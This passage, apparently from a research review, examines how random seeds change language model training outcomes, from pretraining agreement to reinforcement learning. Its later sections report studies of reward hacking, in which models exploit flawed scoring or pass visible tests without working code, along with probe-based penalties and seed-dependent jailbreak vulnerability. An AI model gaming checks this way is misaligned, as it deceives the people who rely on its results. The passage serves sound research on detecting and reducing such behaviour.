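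They measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for answers that match by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With four options, each chosen equally often, $p_e$ is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means the models agree on 62.5 per cent of the questions. In these runs, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 around step 10,000. The researchers suspect the early peak is an artefact of the models all starting with the same wrong default answer.

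Accuracy, by contrast, was generally consistent across seeds. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in their loss during training. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language model pretraining is largely stable. With a kappa of 0.5, that stability applies to how many questions the models get right, and much less to which ones.

They also found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but they attribute these to unreliable tests. The BERT results may also partly reflect unreliable tests, although models fine-tuned many times from the same pretraining run resembled each other.

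Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks across three seeds. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and substantial differences remained when only the initial weights changed. Part of the contrast may arise because an average over many tasks can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Perplexity, which is the log-loss on a different scale, was one of the few stable measures in the 1.3-billion-parameter runs.

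### KL divergence between two seeds

Accuracy and kappa only register a model's chosen answer. Fehlauer and colleagues instead compared the full set of probabilities that two models give to the next token, using the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(A \,\|\, B) = \sum_w p_A(w)\,\ln\frac{p_A(w)}{p_B(w)}$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the models give identical probabilities, and it has no upper limit.

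Suppose only two words can come next. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and model B gives each 0.5. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(A \,\|\, B) = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

In the other direction, the result is 0.511, because the measure weights each word by the probabilities of the model that comes first.

Fehlauer and colleagues took five of the ten PolyPythias runs at each size and, at many points in training, averaged the divergence over pairs of runs and over 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on. The values for single tokens vary widely. One of the lowest, 0.013, was for "ptions", which is easy to predict after "exce" or "descri". One of the highest, 2.87, was for "LEY".

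### Four phases

The divergence between seeds went through four phases.

Until about step 16, the models had hardly learned anything. They gave every token roughly the same probability, and the divergence between seeds barely changed.

From about step 16 to step 256, the models quickly became more alike as they learned how common each token is, regardless of context. The data has only one set of token frequencies, so every run learned nearly the same thing.

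From about step 256 to step 2,000, the models quickly diverged. They were starting to use the preceding text, and each run did so differently at first.

After about step 2,000, the models slowly became more alike again. This began at about the time they formed induction heads, the circuits that continue repeated patterns. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these circuits may stabilize training, but their only evidence is the timing.

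The first three phases took up less than 2 per cent of training, and the slow reconvergence took up the rest. Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest hardly reconverged and ended training about as far apart as they had started.

The pattern also appeared when the models had to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. The MultiBERTs showed the later divergence and slow reconvergence too, but their saved copies leave out the early steps. The main measurements use a small sample of English text, and Fehlauer and colleagues say the gradual rise in the learning rate during the early steps may distort the first phases.

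### Better and less alike at once

The log-loss of these models fell throughout training, including the phase when they came to agree less with each other. Two models can both improve while agreeing less because they can learn different parts of the right answer first.

In an invented language, each of two contexts determines which of two words comes next. At first, two models, A and B, have learned only that the words are equally common. Then A learns which word follows the first context, and B learns which follows the second. Finally, each model learns the other context too. The table gives the probability each model assigns to the correct word in each context, each model's average loss, and the average divergence $\mathrm{KL}(A \,\|\, B)$.

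| Stage | Model A | Model B | Loss of each model | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| One context each | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Both contexts | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |

The stages correspond to the second, third and fourth phases. The models in the first row agree perfectly because they have learned the same few things. Agreement between seeds is therefore a poor sign of quality early in training, and models can disagree while steadily improving.

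Here the data bring the models back together, because model A keeps training on the second context until it learns it. This differs from the two-option example, where a policy learns from its own choices and nothing corrects a run that has drifted. If training stopped at the second stage, the models would keep their differences, and real training always stops before the models have learned everything.

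### The words on which models stay apart

Fehlauer and colleagues also compared tokens by frequency and word type. Frequent tokens stayed fairly similar across seeds after step 256, while rare tokens diverged sharply and were less similar at the end of training than at the start. Function words such as "the", "of" and "might" ended up more alike than nouns, adjectives and verbs. Because function words are also frequent, the researchers fitted a regression that included both frequency and word type, and it supported both findings.

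Divergence between seeds was low on tokens that the finished model could predict with near certainty. On the other tokens, it depended little on how hard the token was to predict.

These models have at most 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, extended the comparison to groups of runs with up to 9.7 billion parameters. They averaged the log-probabilities of several models into one pooled prediction and measured how much this lowered the loss. The reduction equals the average KL divergence from the pooled prediction to the single models, so it is another measure of disagreement.

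Disagreement fell with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0.08 and 0.20 depending on the model family. Halving the disagreement takes 32 times as many parameters when $\gamma$ is 0.20, and almost 6,000 times as many when it is 0.08. The family that reaches 9.7 billion parameters has a $\gamma$ of 0.20. If the trend continued, its disagreement at a trillion parameters would still be about 40 per cent of the value at 9.7 billion.

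As models grew, their shared error shrank faster than their disagreement, so disagreement made up a growing share of the remaining error. Disagreement was also higher on chess games, chemical formulas, music notation and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text. In the researchers' own family of small models, more data made little difference after an early period.

Larger models thus agree more across seeds, but the evidence gives no reason to expect the differences to vanish at any practical size.

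### Runs with a shared beginning

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested how early the differences between runs arise. They trained one small model partway, made copies and let each copy continue on the remaining data in a different order. Then they compared the disagreement among the copies with that among fully separate runs. If $b/T$ is the fraction of training that the copies share, the fraction of disagreement lost is about

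$$0.857 \left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

By this formula, sharing the first half of training removes 63 per cent of the disagreement between copies. Sharing only the first eighth removes 34 per cent, so early training has a disproportionately large effect. This is a form of the path dependence that Hebbar and Hubinger described, and it arises in supervised training without any feedback between a policy and its data.

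The experiment also separates the effects of initial weights and data order. Copies that share only the first 0.5 per cent of training have nearly the same starting weights and differ almost entirely in the order of their data, yet by the formula they disagree about 92 per cent as much as runs that differ in both. Runs that differ only in their initial weights also disagree nearly as much as runs that differ in both. Either source alone is enough to make two models diverge, as Nagarajan and colleagues found for agents playing Breakout.

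### What later training inherits

Differences between pretraining runs remained after further training in the BERT experiments. Developers also train pretrained models further before releasing them as chatbots, and differences in which prompts the models refuse can remain after that stage too. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave models identical safety training on example answers and preferences, without reinforcement learning. Per-prompt refusal patterns then correlated at 0.984 within one pretraining run, 0.811 across pretraining seeds and 0.779 across datasets.

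Models' inner workings may follow a similar pattern. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how much attention models pay to each token. A pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version agreed at 0.97, while two Pythia models with different pretraining seeds agreed at 0.82. The second comparison used longer texts, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

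### Agreement in prediction and agreement in objective

The more often a situation appears in the pretraining data, the more fully the data determine the model's prediction. When a phrase occurs once or never, the model's behaviour depends on how it generalizes from other text, which can vary with the seed. This explains why models trained with different seeds make similar predictions for common words but differ on rare ones, and why BERT models with equal test scores differ on sentences that break a familiar pattern.

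Close agreement on ordinary text would not show that two models have the same objective. The maze agent that goes to the cheese and the one that goes to the corner can make identical moves in every training maze, and the KL divergence between them would then be zero. An average can also hide a large difference in a rare context, even one where the decision matters. Suppose models A and B agree exactly in 999 contexts out of 1,000, but in the last one A gives 95 per cent to one word and 5 per cent to another, while B does the reverse. The divergence in that context is 2.65, but the average is less than 0.003.

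Different predictions are weak evidence of different objectives. Two models that expect different surnames after "Dr" have learned different facts or make different guesses, and we can't infer from this what goals either would pursue.

It is also unclear what goal a purely pretrained model would have, because its training text comes from people with many different aims. A good model continues the record of a chess game with strong moves if the players seem strong and with blunders if they seem weak. If models trained from two seeds agree on both continuations, they have learned the same range of players, and the log-loss does not train either of them to prefer winning. Post-training narrows that range, and when it uses rewards, it adds its own seed effects.

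Language models can be tested in the same way as the maze agents, with training that fits two goals and a test in which those goals lead to different behavior. Shah and colleagues did this with Gopher, giving it ten examples that fitted two rules. They reported the result for only one pretrained model, so it doesn't show whether a model pretrained with another seed would have learned the same rule. The families of models that differ only in their seed would allow a direct test, although the smaller models may be too weak to learn either rule from ten examples.

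## Reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model

When developers apply reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model, they usually start every run from the same trained weights, whereas each Procgen agent starts from random ones. The runs therefore share a pretraining seed, which can affect traits such as which prompts a model refuses, and they can differ only because of chance events in the later training. These include the order of the training problems, the answers the model happens to produce, and often the initial values of an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers train instead of the whole network.

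### How a rare behaviour spreads

In each step of training, the model answers every prompt in a batch several times, a program or another model scores the answers, and the update favours the high-scoring ones, as it does in games. Many researchers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. It compares the reward $r$ of each answer with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt:

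$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If the model gives 16 answers and only one earns a reward of 1, that answer gets an advantage of 3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. If eight answers earn the reward, each of the eight gets an advantage of only 1, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly than a common one.

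If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Mendi and Bent (2026) found in *Why2Speak* that this limits what GRPO can correct. When a model was so confident in a wrong decision that all its sampled answers agreed, training had no better answer to reinforce.

Reward hacking means getting a high reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task. Suppose a pretrained model does this in one answer out of 10,000, and each training step samples 256 answers. Each step then has a 2.5 per cent chance of including such an answer, and the first one appears after 40 steps on average. But one run in ten will sample one within about 4 steps, and one in ten will still not have sampled one after 90.

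Once the behaviour has appeared and earned a reward, the update makes it more likely, so later batches contain it more often. The same feedback let a policy drift between two equally good options when it drew its own samples. Here, though, the behaviour earns more than the average answer, so every run in which it appears shifts towards it, and chance mainly affects when that happens.

### When reward hacking takes over

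In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured when reward hacking begins in 325 training runs with 33 recipes. They trained two language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, to write code. The scoring had a deliberate flaw, so an answer could earn the full reward by solving the problem or by exploiting the flaw. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the flaw. If a run never reached that point, they counted its last step as the onset.

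How often a model exploited the scoring before training did not determine the onset, and some models that did so more often took much longer to reach it. The training recipe strongly affected the onset, even for the same starting model. Sampling more answers per problem could make the onset earlier, which fits the arithmetic above. Quadrupling the answers per step raises the chance of meeting a one-in-10,000 behaviour from 2.5 to 9.7 per cent.

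Reward hacking also began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. Training before the reinforcement learning stage can also affect when hacking begins. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), three small models first learned from example answers, some of which showed reward hacking. In all three, hacking took off earliest when 10 or 20 per cent of the examples showed it and latest when 5 per cent did.

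Repeated runs of one recipe also reached the onset at different steps, although they trained on the same problems in the same order. To measure this spread, Deng and colleagues ran eight recipes ten times each on the larger model. They split each set of ten runs randomly in half, used the median onset of one half to predict the median of the other, and repeated this 100 times. The prediction was off by 23.5 per cent on average, or about 24 steps for a median onset at step 100.

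The error was 9 per cent for the recipe that put easy problems first and 45 per cent for the recipe that put the problems most prone to hacking last. It was exactly 0 for one recipe with a low learning rate, probably because no run reached the onset, so all of them got the same final step.

### Predicting the spread with a simulator

Five runs are an expensive and unreliable way to predict the onset, so Deng and colleagues built a simulator that leaves out the network. For each training problem, it keeps the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, exploit the scoring, or do neither. At every step it draws random answers according to these probabilities, as many as the recipe prescribes, and then updates the probabilities for all the problems:

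$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

$S_t$ contains the probabilities at step $t$, and $B_t$ contains the answers drawn. The simulator multiplies matching entries ($\odot$), then rescales the results so that each problem's probabilities add up to 1 ($\propto$). The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens behaviours that the model already shows on a problem. The term $\beta$ spreads effects between problems, so rewarded hacking on one problem can introduce hacking on another where the model had never tried it.

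Suppose the probabilities for one problem are 0.10 for a correct answer, 0.02 for hacking and 0.88 for anything else. If the latest batch gives hacking an $\alpha$ of 1.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.01, and leaves the other two values unchanged, the new value for hacking is $1.5 \times 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04$. After the three values are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of hacking is 0.039, nearly double what it was. The real simulator makes this kind of update on a logarithmic scale and smooths it over several steps.

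Deng and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to ten runs of the smaller model. They then sampled answers from the untrained larger model to set the starting probabilities, and simulated 100 runs for each of the eight recipes. The simulator's median onset was off by 11.3 per cent, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs. The simulator also ranked the recipes more accurately than the five runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

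Part of this advantage comes from the number of runs. The median of five runs varies a lot by chance, and the 23.5 per cent comes from comparing two such medians. A simulator can produce 100 runs with almost no compute, so its median is stable. The simulator was hardly better than five real runs at predicting the step by which a fifth of the runs reach the onset (a loss of 0.079 against 0.083), so it's less useful for judging how early an unlucky run might go wrong.

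Simulated runs of one recipe differ only in which answers the simulator draws, yet their onsets approximate the spread of the real ones, so sampling luck probably explains much of the difference between seeds. Developers can't predict the onset of a particular run, because they can't know its draws in advance, but they can predict the distribution of onsets and use it to choose a recipe. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to select four orders of the training problems, and in real training the onset came 96.6 per cent later on average than with four ordinary orders.

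These differences are in timing, since two runs that reach the onset at steps 80 and 120 are heading for the same behaviour. But if a developer stops both runs at step 100, one finished model exploits the scoring in about half of its answers or more, and the other does so less often.

### Runs that end in different places

In some training setups, every seed leads to the same result. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports GRPO training with a flawed scoring program on a model that already gave many wrong answers that the program accepted. In all five seeds, training increased the share of answers the program accepted and reduced the share that were correct. On average, the accepted share rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, and the correct share fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent.

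Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, found a training recipe whose runs ended differently from seed to seed. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on short programming problems for 120 steps, using ten seeds. They rewarded the model for passing one test that it could see, with a small deduction for long programs, and used hidden tests to check whether its programs worked.

They tested each final model on 60 new problems and sorted the runs into three groups. A run had collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5 per cent of the problems. A run was hacking if the share of problems on which it passed the visible test was more than 30 percentage points above the share on which it passed all the tests. They called the rest honest.

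They then repeated the ten runs with a penalty. After each answer, the training program added a question asking whether the model had responded truthfully. A small classifier read the network's internal state at that point and estimated the probability that the answer was a hack, and the program subtracted ten times this probability from the reward. (The paper's own monitor works differently, by reading the internal states that the model computes while it writes the code.) The runs ended as follows:

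| End state after 120 steps | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 2 |
| Collapsed | 2 | 1 |
| Honest | 1 | 7 |

If the penalty had no effect, a difference this large in the number of honest runs would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

The run in the first column is classed as honest only because of how the term is defined. It passed the visible test on 5 of the 60 problems and all the tests on none, so it was close to collapse. The seven hacking runs passed the visible test on at least 90 per cent of the problems but all the tests on only one problem each. Without the penalty, no seed produced a model that could solve the problems. The seed affected whether the model learned to earn the reward, but nothing in the results suggests that it made any model prefer real solutions.

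The runs with the penalty are better evidence that the seed can change what a model pursues. The seven honest runs solved between 23 and 45 per cent of the problems completely. One of the two hacking runs was only just over the threshold, with 68 per cent on the visible test and 35 per cent on all tests. The other scored 92 per cent on the visible test and 7 per cent on all tests, much like the runs without the penalty. That model had learned to pass the visible test, while most models from the same recipe had learned to write working programs more often. This difference is the closest parallel to the maze agents that split between the line and the gem, although here, unlike in the maze, the penalty should have made the two behaviours earn different rewards in training.

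Jiang and colleagues' main experiments, on a model with 8 billion parameters, suggest that seeds matter most when the rewards for hacking and honesty are nearly balanced. Some training problems had faulty visible tests that no correct program could pass. Hacks made up 82 per cent of the answers that passed the visible tests on new problems when there was no penalty, and 5 per cent late in training when the penalty was ten times the classifier's estimate.

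With a penalty equal to the estimate itself, the share of hacking late in training averaged 51 per cent over six seeds, with a 95 per cent interval from 18 to 84. That interval implies a standard deviation between seeds of roughly 40 points, compared with 50 if half the seeds were at 0 per cent and half at 100. So some runs had probably almost stopped hacking, while others hacked almost all the time.

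A label assigned at one step can also miss differences in timing. In another group of ten runs, trained with a strong penalty from the paper's own monitor, one run submitted no programs at step 120 and would have counted as collapsed. By step 240 it passed the visible tests honestly on 17 per cent of the problems. A second run submitted almost nothing at step 120 and had not recovered by step 360.

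### How much skill varies

The largest differences in skill between runs come from training with meaningless rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, rewarded answers to arithmetic problems at random. They started eight runs from the same saved copy of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 13.5 per cent of the problems. After 500 steps, four of the runs solved between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. Since the average gain over all eight was 26.8 points, the other four must have ended, on average, within about six points of where they started.

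A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from abilities the model already had but rarely used. Mao and colleagues tested this with prompts made of random tokens. When these prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the score of the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23 per cent.

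Runs can differ widely even when the model does not generate its own training data. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues stored answers from an earlier copy of the model and trained the later copy on them with random rewards in 16 runs. The best run reached 80 per cent, a gain of 66.5 points, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs must have gained less than half a point on average.

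When rewards track correct answers, skill usually varies much less. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on coding problems with three seeds. The standard deviation of the success rate was at most about 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical runs of a coding agent, one of which had a different learning rate, and found a spread of about 1.6 points on tasks like those in training and 2.0 points on other tasks.

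Differences of this size still matter when researchers compare methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises against claiming a 2-point accuracy gain based on a single reinforcement learning run.

Supervised fine-tuning can be noisier than this. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a language model on worked examples so that it would reason in Greek. They ran the same recipe with three seeds, which changed only the order of the examples and the adapter's initial weights. The average scores on a Greek benchmark were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the recipe in single runs, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

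The low-scoring run also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41 per cent of the questions, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the others. Other behaviour hardly differed between runs. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. Every example of reasoning in the training data was in Greek, so each run had the same clear target. The agreement on language could still hide small differences, because all three models were at the top of the scale.

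These figures show that a large spread in skill between seeds isn't specific to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning may not be noisier in general, because the tasks and models differ from those in the reinforcement learning studies, and with only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7 points.

### Whether a model uses its own reasoning

Seeds can also change how a model reaches its decisions. Mendi and Bent trained a model with 8 billion parameters to decide at each point in a group conversation whether to speak or stay silent. The model writes out its reasoning before it decides, and they wanted to know whether the decision depends on this text.

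They changed the reasoning in two ways. In one, they kept the first half and removed the rest, and in the other, they replaced the removed reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. Before reinforcement learning, the model changed its decision in 27.7 per cent of cases when it kept half of its reasoning and in 40.3 per cent when it had only filler. The 12.6-point gap measures how much the content of the reasoning matters.

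From this starting model, they ran reinforcement learning with two rewards and three seeds each. One reward counted only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when a correct decision depended on the reasoning. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| With a bonus for using the reasoning | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

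With the simpler reward, the effect changed sign between seeds. In the second run, the model's decisions were closer to the originals with only filler than with half of its own reasoning. Each of the three results was statistically significant by itself, because the test compared many conversations within one run and did not account for differences between runs.

With the bonus, the gap stayed positive in all three runs and averaged 8.4 points, against 2.9 for the simpler reward. But the runs with the simpler reward vary so much that the uncertainty in this comparison is about as large as the difference between the averages. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers who compare one run per reward could mistake variation between seeds for an effect of the reward.

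These are differences in strategy. Every model was rewarded for correct decisions about when to speak, and the decisions were about equally good under both rewards. Whether a model's written reasoning affects its decisions matters to anyone who supervises the model by reading that reasoning, but it isn't evidence of what the model is trying to achieve.

### Opinions under three kinds of training

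Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, compared how much the seed changes a model's opinions after supervised learning and after reinforcement learning. They took survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and built training sets in which between 0 and 100 per cent of the answers were the Democratic majority's. They scored each trained model by the share of Democratic answers among those that matched either party's majority, so a score of 0.5 means that the model agrees equally often with both.

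Each model first learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Some then trained further with GRPO or with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer and does not sample new answers from the model. Liu and colleagues ran everything with three seeds. The table gives the typical standard deviation of the score between seeds, across all the mixtures of opinions:

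| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Supervised, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Supervised, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

Changing the seed usually moved a model's score by only a few hundredths. When Liu and colleagues varied the training mixture for one of the models, its score after supervised training ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, so the training data determined which side a model took.

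Adding DPO lowered the variation in all three models, while adding GRPO roughly doubled it in Qwen3, nearly tripled it in OLMo-2 and lowered it in Llama. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO adds randomness because the model samples its own answers, so different seeds lead to different answers and rewards. This fits the earlier argument that a fixed dataset pulls every run towards the same point. But DPO's stability may come partly from exaggerating the majority opinion in the training data more than GRPO did, since scores near 0 or 1 have little room to vary. With three seeds per setting, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

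Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring what reinforcement learning makes a model favour, but its measure confounds opinions with option numbers. In training, each opinion always appeared with the same number, so a preference for either would fit the training data, just as going to the cheese or to the corner did in the maze. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the training mixture reversed in most cases, which suggests that the models had learned to prefer certain numbers as well as, or instead of, certain opinions. They compared seeds only in the original order, so the comparison can't show whether some seeds learned the opinion and others the number.
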